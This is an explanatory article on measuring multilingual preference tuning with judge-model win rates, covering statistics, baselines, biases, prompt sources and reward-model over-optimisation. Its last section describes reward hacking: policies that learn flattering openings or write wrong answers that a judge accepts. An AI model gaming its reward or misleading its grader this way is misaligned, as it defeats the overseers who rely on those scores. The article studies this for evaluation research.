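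That ratio implies an average correlation of about 0.28 between two versions of the same problem. If the verdicts in Dang and colleagues' test were equally correlated across languages, the standard error of the 16.4-point margin would be 3.7 points instead of 1.4, and the interval would run from about 9 to 24. This is only an illustration, because maths scores may be more or less correlated across languages than a judge's preferences are. Anyone with the verdicts can compute the actual standard error.

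Resampling, or bootstrapping, gets the same result without a formula. The evaluator draws 200 questions at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and computes the average margin using all 23 verdicts for each question drawn. The evaluator repeats this a thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing single verdicts instead would treat the Turkish and Dutch versions of a question as unrelated and make the interval too narrow. Repeated answers to one prompt and verdicts in both orders have to stay with their question for the same reason.

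*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also applies the clustered formula, but gives languages as an example of clusters. An average over 23 named languages needs clustering by question. Clustering by language suits the claim that the policy would also win in languages outside the test. The 23 languages are then a sample, and the uncertainty depends mostly on how much the margin varies between languages.

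### How the baseline and the average shape the headline

A win rate measures a distance between two models, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the policy. Dang and colleagues tested the same policy against four baselines, with these win rates in per cent:

| Baseline | English | Turkish | Korean | Average of 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B (the policy before tuning) | 53.0 | 54.5 | 50.5 | 53.4 |
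| Gemma-1.1-7B | 53.0 | 73.0 | 64.0 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.5 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 72.4 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 36.5 | 88.0 | 86.5 | 77.5 |

Of the three languages, Korean gives the policy its highest win rate against Llama-3 and its lowest against Aya 23. The 89% therefore mostly reflects Llama-3's weak Korean rather than the effect of preference tuning. Averaged over all the languages, the untuned Aya 23 beat Llama-3 on 66.6% of the questions, so tuning accounts for only 5.8 points of the policy's 72.4%.

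*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) shows the same effect in reverse. The paper used DPO to tune EuroLLM-9B, an open model for European languages. With a Qwen model as the judge, the tuned version won 54% to 58% of comparisons with the model before tuning in seven languages. Against Google's larger Gemma3-12B, the untuned model won only 10% to 17% of comparisons, and tuning changed those figures by a few points at most. The two baselines therefore give very different impressions of the tuned model.

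A baseline can also be too strong to be informative. Lushtaku and colleagues compared eight open models with Gemini 2.5 Flash on Polish prompts, and five of them each won between 2% and 3% of the time. On AlpacaEval, an English benchmark with an older GPT-4 model as its baseline, the same five ranged from 9% to 44%. They may be about equally poor in Polish, but win rates can't establish this when nearly every verdict is a loss. Using the model before tuning as the baseline rarely causes this problem, because it is usually close to the policy in quality.

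Lushtaku and colleagues list two further problems with relying on one baseline. A judge may prefer model A to B, B to C and C to A, and it may favour a baseline from its own model family. They instead estimate an Elo rating for each model from comparisons with many models in Chatbot Arena. This rating is a single number used to predict the model's results against all the others. When they replaced the human votes for 20 models with a judge's verdicts, the ratings were off by 54 points on average. A 54-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 58%, so an error of that size is as large as the lead in the Turkish example. The method can place a new model among very different ones, but it is too imprecise to measure most effects of preference tuning.

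Averaging over languages also requires a choice of weights, and the usual choice is to weight every language equally. The policy of Dang and colleagues lost to Llama-3 in English and narrowly in French, but won in the other 21 languages. If half of a product's questions were in English and the rest were spread evenly over the other languages, the win rate would fall from 72.4% to 55.8%, and the margin from 48 points to 15. Equal weights are reasonable for a claim about serving languages equally, and weights based on usage are reasonable for a claim about the average question.

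An average can also hide differences between languages. In the comparison of Aya Expanse with Qwen2.5, the margin averaged 49 points but ranged from −21 in English to 93 in Hebrew. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend reporting each language, and grouping languages by whether the models officially support them. A large win is easy to get in a language that the baseline was never meant to handle, and a few such languages can account for much of the average margin.

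### What order swaps remove

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Suppose the policy's answer is better on 60% of the prompts and worse on 40%, so the true margin is 20 points. On a random quarter of the prompts, the judge picks the first answer regardless of quality. If the policy's answer always comes first, it wins that whole quarter, and its measured margin is 40 points. If it always comes second, it loses that quarter, and the measured margin is −10 points.

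Putting the answers in random order splits that quarter evenly between the two models, so the policy has 57.5% wins and 42.5% losses, a margin of 15 points. This removes the unfair advantage, but the margin is still too small because chance decides a quarter of the verdicts.

Judging each pair in both orders, called an order swap, identifies these verdicts because the two orders produce different winners. If the evaluator counts each such conflict as a tie, the policy has 45% wins, 30% losses and 25% ties. The margin is again 15 points, and its standard error is about 14% smaller than with random order, but the method requires twice as many judgments. Dropping the conflicts would bring the margin back to 20 points, but only because the example assigned them to prompts at random. In practice, conflicts are more likely on close pairs, and dropping those pairs exaggerates the difference between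 the models.

Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a bias toward a property of the answers themselves. A judge biased toward long answers will pick the longer one in either position, so its verdicts will look consistent. The same is true of self-preference and of a bias toward translationese. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* demonstrates the translationese bias directly, using GPT-4o as the judge and 200 pairs of texts in each of 30 languages. In each pair, one text was written by a person and the other was a version of it that had been machine-translated into another language and back. GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders, and only the consistent verdicts were kept. It still sometimes picked the machine-translated version in every group of languages, and did so much more often in low-resource ones.

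The researchers also found that the judges tended to pick the text whose internal representation was closer to English, and the text that was easier to predict from an English translation. These are correlations, so they do not establish why the judges behave this way. Dang and colleagues built their preference data to steer the policy away from translationese, using machine-translated answers as the worse option in 91% of the pairs. Whatever the cause of the bias, a judge that has it would undervalue that improvement most in the languages with the least data, and swapping the order of the answers would not reveal the problem.

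### Length-controlled win rates

Preference tuning often makes answers longer. In a summarisation test by Dang and colleagues, the untuned model's summaries averaged 138 tokens and the best DPO model's averaged 234. If the judge is biased towards longer answers, part of the DPO model's win rate comes from the extra length.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions:

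P(judge picks the policy) = σ(model + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + instruction).

The model term represents how much better the policy is in general. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The middle term represents length, and its coefficient φ measures how strongly length predicts the judge's choices. Because tanh flattens for large values, lengthening an answer that is already much longer has little further effect. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

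Suppose that for one prompt the model term is 0.1, φ is 0.5, the instruction term is zero, and the policy's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.5 × 0.76, or 0.38, and the predicted chance of a win is σ(0.1 + 0.38), or 62%. Without the length term it is σ(0.1), or 52%, so most of the apparent lead came from length.

The length correction keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the policy and the baseline turns a score of 60% into 40%. To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told a GPT-4 model to be either concise or detailed and compared these answers with its normal ones. The raw win rate rose from 22.9% for concise answers to 64.3% for detailed ones, while the length-controlled win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction raised the correlation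 with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this improvement was not quite conclusive (p = 0.07).

Length control can discount real improvements when extra length is useful. If tuning taught a policy to add a missing step to its explanations, its answers would be both longer and better, and the regression can't fully separate the two effects. It also doesn't correct for any other bias. Dubois and colleagues estimated the instruction terms from the results of more than 120 models, and few languages have results from anywhere near that many. The length coefficient should probably be separate for each language too, since a judge's preference for long answers may differ between Turkish and English.

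In a recent multilingual example, Zhang and colleagues report length-controlled win rates of 54% to 58%, counting ties as half a win, with standard errors of up to 2.7 points. The smallest lead over 50% was 3.8 points, in Danish, which is less than two standard errors if the Danish standard error is near 2.7 points. When they replaced the Qwen judge with one from Mistral, the Danish lead shrank to 1.1 points, so the result still depended on the judge even with length controlled.

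### Where the prompts come from

The prompts determine what a win rate is about. These are some of the sets that evaluators use for open-ended questions:

| Prompt set | Prompts per language | Languages | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya evaluation suite, Dolly part | 200 | 101 | English questions, machine-translated, with human corrections in some languages |
| Aya evaluation suite, human-annotated part | 250 | 7 | Written by people in each language |
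| m-ArenaHard v0.1 | 500 | 23 | Difficult English chatbot requests, machine-translated |
| m-ArenaHard v2.0 | 498 | 23 | A newer set of English requests, machine-translated |

Dang and colleagues used the Dolly questions, which are easy to translate because they avoid particular cultures and places. But this also leaves out many questions where knowing about the language's speakers would matter.

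The m-ArenaHard prompts are harder. They come from Arena-Hard, an English benchmark of demanding requests from Chatbot Arena users, and the second version covers coding, maths and creative writing. Zhang and colleagues used version 2.1, which extends to languages such as Irish and Maltese. Results also depend on the baseline and the judge. Lushtaku and colleagues used Aya Expanse 8B as the baseline for v0.1 and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash for v2.0, so a win rate of 40% could be poor on v0.1 but impressive on v2.0. Anugraha and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge for v2.0, where others had used GPT-4o.

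The win rate also depends on the mix of topics in the test set. Kreutzer and colleagues sorted the m-ArenaHard prompts in four languages by topic and length. Aya Expanse won in every category except maths, machine learning and puzzles, where Qwen2.5 was clearly better. Qwen2.5 also tended to win on long prompts. A test set with more puzzles would have produced a different overall winner in some languages.

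Translating the prompts can favour one of the models. Kreutzer and colleagues took the 250 human-written Aya prompts in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish, and machine-translated them into another language and back. They compared Aya Expanse 8B with Google's Gemma 2 9B on the original and translated versions. Aya Expanse led by 18 points on the originals. Its lead grew by 2 points on average with Google Translate and by 14 points with Aya Expanse 32B as the translator.

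The researchers suspect that Aya Expanse handles awkward prompts better because it saw many translations in training. They also connect the shift to translation quality, but this can't be the whole explanation, because NLLB, an older translation model, had the lowest quality score of the four translators and shifted the lead by only 6 points. The largest shift came from a translator in the same family as one of the models being compared, and its phrasing may have suited that smaller model. Translating twice probably does more damage than an ordinary one-way translation, and many of the individual shifts were not statistically significant. Still, it would be unwise to translate the test set with a model from the same family as the policy.

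Kreutzer and colleagues recommend using prompts written in the target language wherever possible. Otherwise, they recommend using the best available translator, having people correct the translations, and measuring translation quality on a sample. Native prompts give a better idea than translated ones of how a model serves the people who use each language, but they make languages harder to compare. If the Turkish questions are different from the Dutch ones, a higher win rate in Turkish may only mean that the Turkish questions suited the policy better. An evaluator who can use both kinds of prompt should report the results separately.

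### Answers in the wrong language

Multilingual models sometimes answer a Turkish question in English. Dang and colleagues instructed their judge that answers should be in the right language, but left it to weigh this against the other criteria and pick the "least wrong" answer. A judge could therefore prefer an excellent English answer to a clumsy Turkish answer on one prompt and do the opposite on the next.

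It is safer to decide these cases before the judge sees them. A language-identification program can check every answer. If only one of the two is in the requested language, that answer wins. If both are in the wrong language, the pair is a tie, because neither helps a user who can't read them. Such pairs should still be counted, since otherwise a model could improve its win rate by switching to English on difficult questions. The check needs exceptions for requests to translate into English, for program code, which isn't in a natural language, and for very short answers and closely related languages, where identification is unreliable.

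A strict rule can make a win rate misleading in another way. Suppose the baseline answers 30 of 200 Turkish prompts in English, while the policy always answers in Turkish. The rule counts those 30 as wins for the policy. On the other 170 prompts, the judge records 75 wins, 75 losses and 20 ties. The policy's total is 105 wins, 75 losses and 20 ties, which gives the same 15-point margin as in the earlier example. But its Turkish answers are no better than the baseline's, and tuning has only taught it which language to use. That is an improvement for someone who reads no English, but a single system instruction to answer in Turkish might have achieved the same thing. The report should therefore give each model's share of wrong-language answers and a second win rate for the prompts that both models answered in the right language.

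## What have win rates shown about preference tuning in many languages?

Early evidence on preference tuning outside English was discouraging. Okapi, a 2023 project, tuned separate models for 26 languages on preference data that relied heavily on translation, and multilingual models with no preference tuning outperformed them. In a 2024 study that became the template for later work, Dang and colleagues investigated whether the tuning methods were failing in other languages or the data was too poor.

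### Eight policies from one starting model

The team machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 other languages. Two Cohere models then answered each prompt. Command R+, which Cohere trained for multilingual use, answered in the prompt's language. Command, which is proficient mainly in English, answered in English, and the team translated its answer. Cohere's reward model labelled the better answer of each pair.

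The team built four sets of preference data from this material. Three had 50,000 prompts each: one in English only, one split evenly among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, and one spread over all 23 languages, with about 2,200 per language. The fourth had 10,000 prompts in each of the 23 languages, or 230,000 in total. The team trained one DPO policy and one RLOO policy on each set, starting from Aya 23 8B each time. DPO learned from the labelled pairs, while RLOO used only the prompts from each set.

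GPT-4-Turbo then compared every policy with Aya 23 8B on 200 prompts per language. These are the averages over the 23 languages, in per cent, with the margin in English for comparison:

| Method | Preference data | Wins | Losses | Margin | Margin in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | English only | 43.3 | 40.6 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| DPO | 5 languages | 43.8 | 39.1 | 4.7 | 22.0 |
| DPO | 23 languages | 47.0 | 37.1 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
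| DPO | 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2 | 39.0 | 11.2 | 26.5 |
| RLOO | English only | 46.4 | 38.9 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| RLOO | 5 languages | 54.4 | 35.8 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| RLOO | 23 languages | 54.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| RLOO | 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 53.4 | 37.0 | 16.4 | 18.0 |

The best policy, RLOO with five languages, won 54.4% of the comparisons. Sharma, Mehta and Raina (2025), in *RLHF*, a survey of alignment methods, misreport this win rate as a gain of 54.4 percentage points. With ties counted as half a win, a gain that large would have taken the model from 50% to 104.4%, which is impossible. By that count, the model actually scored 59.3%, or 9.3 points above parity. They also write that GPT-4 scored the preference pairs. GPT-4 models would then have been used both to train the model and to judge it, which Dang and colleagues deliberately avoided.

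Dang and colleagues conclude that preference data in several languages works better than English data alone, and that online tuning works better than offline tuning. They also find that the benefit extends to languages absent from the preference data. After English-only tuning, the model tuned with RLOO led Aya 23 8B by about 7 points in the other 22 languages, and the one tuned with DPO led by 2. After tuning on five languages, the leads in the remaining 18 were 19.4 points for RLOO and 3.8 for DPO.

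The five-language RLOO policy was further ahead in the languages it had not been tuned on. Its average lead of 18.6 points across all 23 languages implies a lead of 15.7 in the five it was tuned on. So the tuning probably taught something that doesn't depend on the language, such as answering more completely or in a better order. But Aya 23 8B had already learned all 23 languages in its earlier training, so the result is not evidence about languages that a model barely knows.

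### Which of these differences are real?

Each average rests on 4,600 verdicts but only 200 questions, so its margin of error depends on how closely the verdicts on one question agree across languages. For the study's main comparisons, the 95% errors in either direction at the two extremes are:

| Comparison | Lead in points | Error if verdicts are independent | Error if they move together by question |
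|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 5 languages, over Aya 23 8B | 18.6 | 2.7 | 13 |
| RLOO, English only, over Aya 23 8B | 7.5 | 2.7 | 13 |
| DPO, English only, over Aya 23 8B | 2.7 | 2.6 | 13 |
| RLOO with 5 languages over RLOO with English only | 11.1 | 3.8 | 18 |
| RLOO over DPO, 5 languages, judged head to head | 12.6 | 2.7 | 13 |
| RLOO with 5 languages over RLOO with 23 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 18 |
| DPO with 230,000 prompts over DPO with 50,000, 23 languages | 1.3 | 3.8 | 18 |

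If we assume that the verdicts are independent, all eight policies beat Aya 23 8B, although English-only DPO only just does. RLOO also beats DPO on every data set, and training on several languages beats training on English alone, except that DPO's gain from five languages is too small to be sure. Even with this generous assumption, the results don't show whether RLOO does better with five languages or 23.

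The results also don't establish that DPO benefits from more data. Dang and colleagues point out that DPO's win rate rose from 47.0% to 50.2% when they increased the prompts from 50,000 to 230,000. But its loss rate also rose, from 37.1% to 39.0%, and most of the change came from a drop in ties. More data did not help RLOO. Its largest run got markedly worse after half a pass through the data, possibly from over-optimisation, and the table gives that run's best checkpoint.

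If verdicts are perfectly correlated, the three RLOO policies tuned on several languages are still significantly ahead of Aya 23 8B. No difference between methods or between data sets is significant, though the head-to-head result for RLOO and DPO comes close.

With the intermediate correlation that Miller's figures for translated maths problems imply, the error would be about 7 points for a direct contest and 10 for a difference between two policies' leads. RLOO's advantage over DPO on the five-language data would then hold comfortably, and the advantage of five languages over English alone would hold narrowly. Comparing the verdicts on the two policies question by question would probably reduce the error on the second result. None of these errors account for variation between training runs. The study reports one result for each setting, and a single run could take five days on eight high-end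 processors.

Results for single languages are much less certain. The RLOO policy with 230,000 prompts led in all 23 languages, but with only 200 questions per language, its lead exceeds the margin of error in just 13. The corresponding DPO policy led in 22 languages and trailed in Spanish, where it won 39.5% and lost 50.0%. That deficit is also within the margin of error, so it does not establish that DPO harmed the model's Spanish.

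Some other results in the study make the gain over Aya 23 8B more convincing. Against three models from other developers, tuning with 230,000 prompts added between 8 and 16 points to the model's average margin:

| Opponent | Margin before tuning | After DPO | After RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 32.7 | 40.6 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.2 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 42.2 | 52.9 | 58.6 |

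The improvement therefore doesn't depend on using the starting model as the baseline. Either method produced most of it, and RLOO's advantage over DPO was only 2 to 6 points.

The team also had the models summarise news articles in 15 languages. The best RLOO policy won 70.7% of these comparisons and lost 25.3%, while the best DPO policy won 56.7% and lost 37.5%. Length bias can't explain why RLOO did better than DPO, because RLOO's summaries were much shorter, averaging 171 tokens against 234. They were still about a quarter longer than those of Aya 23 8B, so length may account for a little of the gain over that model. Training in 23 languages gave a larger margin than training in five (45.4 points against 34.9), whereas five languages did slightly better on open-ended questions.

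Tuning made little difference on tests with correct answers. Average accuracy on a multilingual set of exam questions was 48.2% before tuning, 48.5% after DPO and 48.0% after RLOO. On school maths problems, it fell from 36.6% to 36.1% after DPO and 35.1% after RLOO. Dang and colleagues present this as good news because tuning did little damage to other abilities. The results also suggest that the tuned models won because their answers were better written, not because they had more knowledge, and verdicts on writing quality depend most on the judge's preferences.

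### How much is 87.3% agreement worth?

That makes the 87.3% agreement between Cohere's reward model and GPT-4-Turbo important. But the answers they compared came from Command and Command R+, two models with unequal multilingual ability. If one answer is usually much better, two judges can agree often even if their criteria differ a lot.

The training pairs came from the same two models and give an idea of how unequal those models were. The reward model ranked the translated Command answer as the worse one 91% of the time. If two judges each preferred Command R+ on 91% of pairs, and their exceptions were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.09, or 83.6%, of the pairs. The observed agreement of 87.3% is not far above that. This is only an illustration, because the 91% comes from different prompts and the study doesn't report how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred Command R+.

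Agreement was 87.9% in English, where Command's answers needed no translation, which counts against translation as the whole explanation. Command R+ may have been the better model in English too. The number of ties is a stronger sign that the test was easy. GPT-4-Turbo declared a tie on 3.1% of these pairs, but on 9.8% when it compared the five-language RLOO policy with Aya 23 8B. The study's conclusions depend on pairs of the second kind, on which the agreement between the two models is unknown and may well be lower.

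The easy contrast can also affect what DPO learns because, as Dang and colleagues acknowledge, the label in most pairs effectively marks which answer was translated. A DPO policy could learn a good deal from these pairs just by avoiding translationese, without learning what makes one natural Turkish answer better than another. RLOO compared the policy's own answers with each other, so it could correct the faults the policy actually had. The advantage of online over offline training may therefore be partly due to whose answers the model learned from.

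### Newer models and newer judges

The most basic finding, that a preference-tuned model beats the same model before tuning, has held up with other models. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) reports win rates for Llama-3-8B on m-ArenaHard, the translated set of difficult requests. With DPO after supervised fine-tuning, the model's win rates against the fine-tuned model alone were 61.6% in Chinese, 61.3% in Indonesian and 64.3% in Korean. These leads are well outside the error of roughly 4 points for a test of up to 500 prompts. The paper's own method, which uses the model's knowledge of English as an anchor, scored 62.2%, 61.9% and 68.8%. Its advantage over ordinary DPO is too small to establish in Chinese and Indonesian, and uncertain in Korean.

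In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested a cheaper method that used no preference labels in the target languages. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages and had the model write 64 answers to each prompt in each language. They scored the answers with Skywork, a reward model built on a multilingual Qwen model but trained only on English preference data. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the answer scoring closest to two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one. An answer with that score is poor but usually still a recognisable attempt at the task. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

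They applied this to EuroLLM-9B and to Tiny Aya, a smaller model from Cohere, and had two judges compare each tuned model with its starting model. One judge was a Qwen model and the other was Magistral, from the French company Mistral. The length-controlled win rates, in per cent, were:

| Language | EuroLLM-9B, Qwen judge | EuroLLM-9B, Magistral judge | Tiny Aya, Qwen judge | Tiny Aya, Magistral judge |
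|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 53.8 | 51.1 | 61.0 | 49.3 |
| Dutch | 58.4 | 55.2 | 66.3 | 53.7 |
| English | 54.9 | 56.9 | 55.5 | 47.4 |
| French | 58.3 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| German | 56.8 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Italian | 54.5 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 50.4 |
| Spanish | 57.0 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 54.9 |
| Average | 56.2 | 54.2 | 61.0 | 51.8 |

Tuning helped EuroLLM-9B in every language according to both judges, Magistral and Qwen. But English has the largest gain with Magistral and one of the smallest with Qwen. For Tiny Aya, the average lead is 11 points with one judge and less than 2 with the other.

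Magistral is the less accurate judge, and random errors pull a win rate towards 50%. Zhang and colleagues measured 90.8% accuracy for the Qwen judge and 78.9% for Magistral on a multilingual benchmark of answer pairs. If a judge is right with probability a and its errors are random, its measured lead is the true lead times 2a − 1, which is 0.82 for Qwen and 0.58 for Magistral. Magistral's leads should then be about 71% of Qwen's. Its expected average lead is 4.4 points for EuroLLM-9B, close to the observed 4.2, but 7.8 points for Tiny Aya, well above the observed 1.8. Random error could therefore explain why the judges disagree about EuroLLM-9B, but probably not why they disagree about Tiny Aya.

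Another possible cause is that the Qwen judge and the Skywork reward model are built on models from the same family. If both favor the same traits in responses, the judge would reward what the policy learned from Skywork. But that doesn't explain why the judges disagree so much more about Tiny Aya, and without human ratings there is no way to tell which judge is more accurate. The gain for EuroLLM-9B is a fair replication of the 2024 result, but the size of the gain for Tiny Aya is still unknown.

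Zhang and colleagues also tuned EuroLLM-9B separately for Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, and the tuned model beat its starting model in all four languages. This is encouraging for languages with less data, but all the languages in their study are European and use the Latin script, so the recipe has not been tested on languages like Hindi or Korean.

The evidence that online tuning beats offline tuning is more complicated. *Aya Expanse* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor to Aya 23. The team first used DPO on a fixed set of other models' answers, then ran three rounds of DPO on new answers from the model itself. They found that the two stages together worked better than either alone, and added 7.1 points to the 8B model's win rate against Google's Gemma 2 9B. The team also merged several versions of the model at each round, so the gain did not come from preference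 tuning alone.

Unlike the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues found that offline DPO did better than online DPO. In their test on Danish, the offline version raised EuroLLM-9B's average score on seven benchmark tasks by about 0.6 points, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. They call the result suggestive because they compared the methods in only one language and gave the online version 16 answers per prompt instead of 64. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because the offline method in the 2024 study learned from Command's and Command R+'s answers, while in Zhang and colleagues' test it learned from EuroLLM-9B's own.

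Perhaps the benefit of preference tuning depends on a model learning from its own answers, whether they are collected before or during training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by tuning EuroLLM-9B on answers written by Tiny Aya, and report that the benefit shrank. Their figures support this only weakly, since the average benchmark gain over seven languages was 0.4 points with the model's own answers and 0.2 with Tiny Aya's.

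The evidence that multilingual preference data works better than English data is even weaker. When Zhang and colleagues tuned EuroLLM-9B on English pairs alone, its benchmark scores in six other languages rose by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 0.9 points when they used pairs in the language being tested. Without Italian, which has only three test sets, the English pairs did slightly better. These benchmarks have right answers, and tuning hardly changed such scores in the 2024 study either, so they are poorly suited to detecting the effect that GPT-4-Turbo's judgments showed in open-ended answers.

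Transfer to languages absent from the preference data has also been replicated only on these benchmarks. EuroLLM-9B gained 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish after tuning on the seven other languages. These gains are tiny, and all three languages have close relatives in the tuning data. The 19.4-point lead in 18 unseen languages has still been measured with only one model and one judge.

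### Win rates in model releases

Developers often announce a multilingual model with win rates against its competitors. Dang, Singh and colleagues report that Aya Expanse won up to 76.6% of comparisons on m-ArenaHard, averaged over 23 languages, and that the 32B version won 54.0% against Llama 3.1 70B, a model with more than twice as many parameters. They tried two judges and found that GPT-4o-mini was biased towards Aya Expanse compared with the larger GPT-4o, so they used GPT-4o. A developer could have reported higher win rates for the same answers by choosing GPT-4o-mini instead.

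Win rates measure everything that went into a model. Before any preference tuning, better fine-tuning data had raised the 8B model's win rate against Gemma 2 9B to 9.1 points above the older Aya 23's. The preference stages that followed added less than that.

Cohere largely abandoned win rates in a later multilingual release. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tiny Aya* that an early version of their model won more than 90% of Welsh comparisons against Gemma3-4B simply because it could produce Welsh, however poor. The result inflated the average across languages and did not show how good the Welsh was. They also found win rates too sensitive to small changes in style and too hard to interpret, since a judge may weigh language in one verdict and accuracy in the next.

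Salamanca and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each answer from 1 to 7 on accuracy, instruction following, coherence and fluency, and converted the average to a scale from 0 to 100. On translated Dolly questions in 66 languages, Tiny Aya scored 86.9 and Gemma3-4B scored 77.6. Gemma3-4B's scores varied four times as much between languages as Tiny Aya's, which a single win rate would have hidden. The ratings are little evidence about preference tuning, however, because Salamanca and colleagues kept that stage minimal. They used it to teach Tiny Aya its name and its list of languages while keeping the model safe, and feared that more preference tuning would make the model forget other skills.

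When Lushtaku and colleagues tested models against Gemini 2.5 Flash, Tiny Aya won 4% of comparisons in Arabic, 3% in both Polish and Ukrainian, and 13% in Chinese. Apertus-8B, another open multilingual model, did about as well with more than twice the parameters. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, won 42% to 43% in Arabic, Polish and Ukrainian, and 58% in Chinese. Because these models differ in size, training data and reasoning, the gaps can't be attributed to preference tuning.

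## Can a reward model grade the policy it helped to train?

Grading a policy with the reward model that helped to train it would take little extra work, but that model's scores rise during training whether or not the answers improve, because the policy is trained to raise them. A second judge, such as the one Dang and colleagues used, helps only if it doesn't share the reward model's mistakes.

### How training finds a reward model's mistakes

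Suppose a reward model overrates Turkish answers that open by complimenting the question. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the few that open this way score slightly higher than equally good answers that don't, so training makes them more probable. After enough steps, nearly every answer opens with a compliment. The reward model can't reveal the problem because it scores every compliment as an improvement. The policy's score keeps rising while its real quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

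Random errors have a milder version of the same effect. Treat each score as the answer's quality plus an independent error. High-scoring answers then tend to be good, but they also tend to have errors in their favour. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution,

expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the errors vary as much as the quality does, a policy whose score rises by 2 has improved in quality by only 1, though quality never falls in this simple model.

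Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that it does fall in practice. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the answers with both. The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

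gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.2, for example, quality would peak when d is 2.5, or at about 1,400 answers per prompt. Beyond that, choosing from more answers would make the chosen one worse. For reinforcement learning, β multiplies the logarithm of d instead of d itself. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It acted like stopping the training early.

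Reward models trained on more data were harder to exploit, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. That threshold comes from 2022 models and may not apply to current ones, but many languages, such as Indonesian in HelpSteer3, have far fewer comparisons.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the effect of data more precisely, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The attainable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the limit that data sets on improvement by only about 40%. A policy tuned on a small preference set should therefore stay closer to its starting model. Both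 studies used a model as the standard of quality, so they can't show how far a reward model departs from human preferences.

Overoptimization also occurs in DPO, even though DPO trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits the GPT-4-judged win rates of policies tuned with DPO and similar methods.

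Over-optimisation also makes a judge's published accuracy less relevant. In the baseline runs of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge's verdicts became less accurate as training went on, because the policy was learning to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. A judge that is right 80% of the time on other models' answers may do much worse on answers from a policy trained against it.

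### Tuning a policy with another language's reward model

Wu and colleagues, who studied reward models that work across languages, graded the policies in several ways, including with the reward models themselves.

They tuned summarisers in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and chat models in English, Spanish and Russian. They paired each policy with the reward model of every language in its task, which gave 36 combinations for summarisation and nine for dialogue. For summarisation they used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, with 64 answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning was ineffective for dialogue, so they concentrated on best-of-n there. All win rates are against the same model after supervised fine-tuning only.

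Surprisingly, reward models trained in a different language from the policy's worked about as well as those trained in the same language. With PaLM 2-L as the judge and best-of-n summaries, their average win rates were 58.8% and 58.7%, respectively. The English reward model did best, averaging 64.7% in the other five languages, compared with 59.3% for those languages' own reward models.

People compared answers only in English and Spanish. They preferred the summarisers tuned by reinforcement learning 59% to 66% of the time, depending on the reward model. In both languages, four of the five foreign reward models led to higher win rates than the native one. But each win rate is based on 250 comparisons and has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so these differences could be due to chance.

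Wu and colleagues also checked how often the prompted judges agreed with people on individual pairs. These are the rates in per cent, where guessing would give about 50:

| Task and language | PaLM 2-L and people | GPT-4 and people | Two people | PaLM 2-L and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, English | 65 | 69 | 63 | 72 |
| Summaries, Spanish | 66 | 62 | 67 | 71 |
| Dialogue, English | 69 | 59 | 63–66 | 75 |
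| Dialogue, Spanish | 62 | 60 | 63–66 | 73 |

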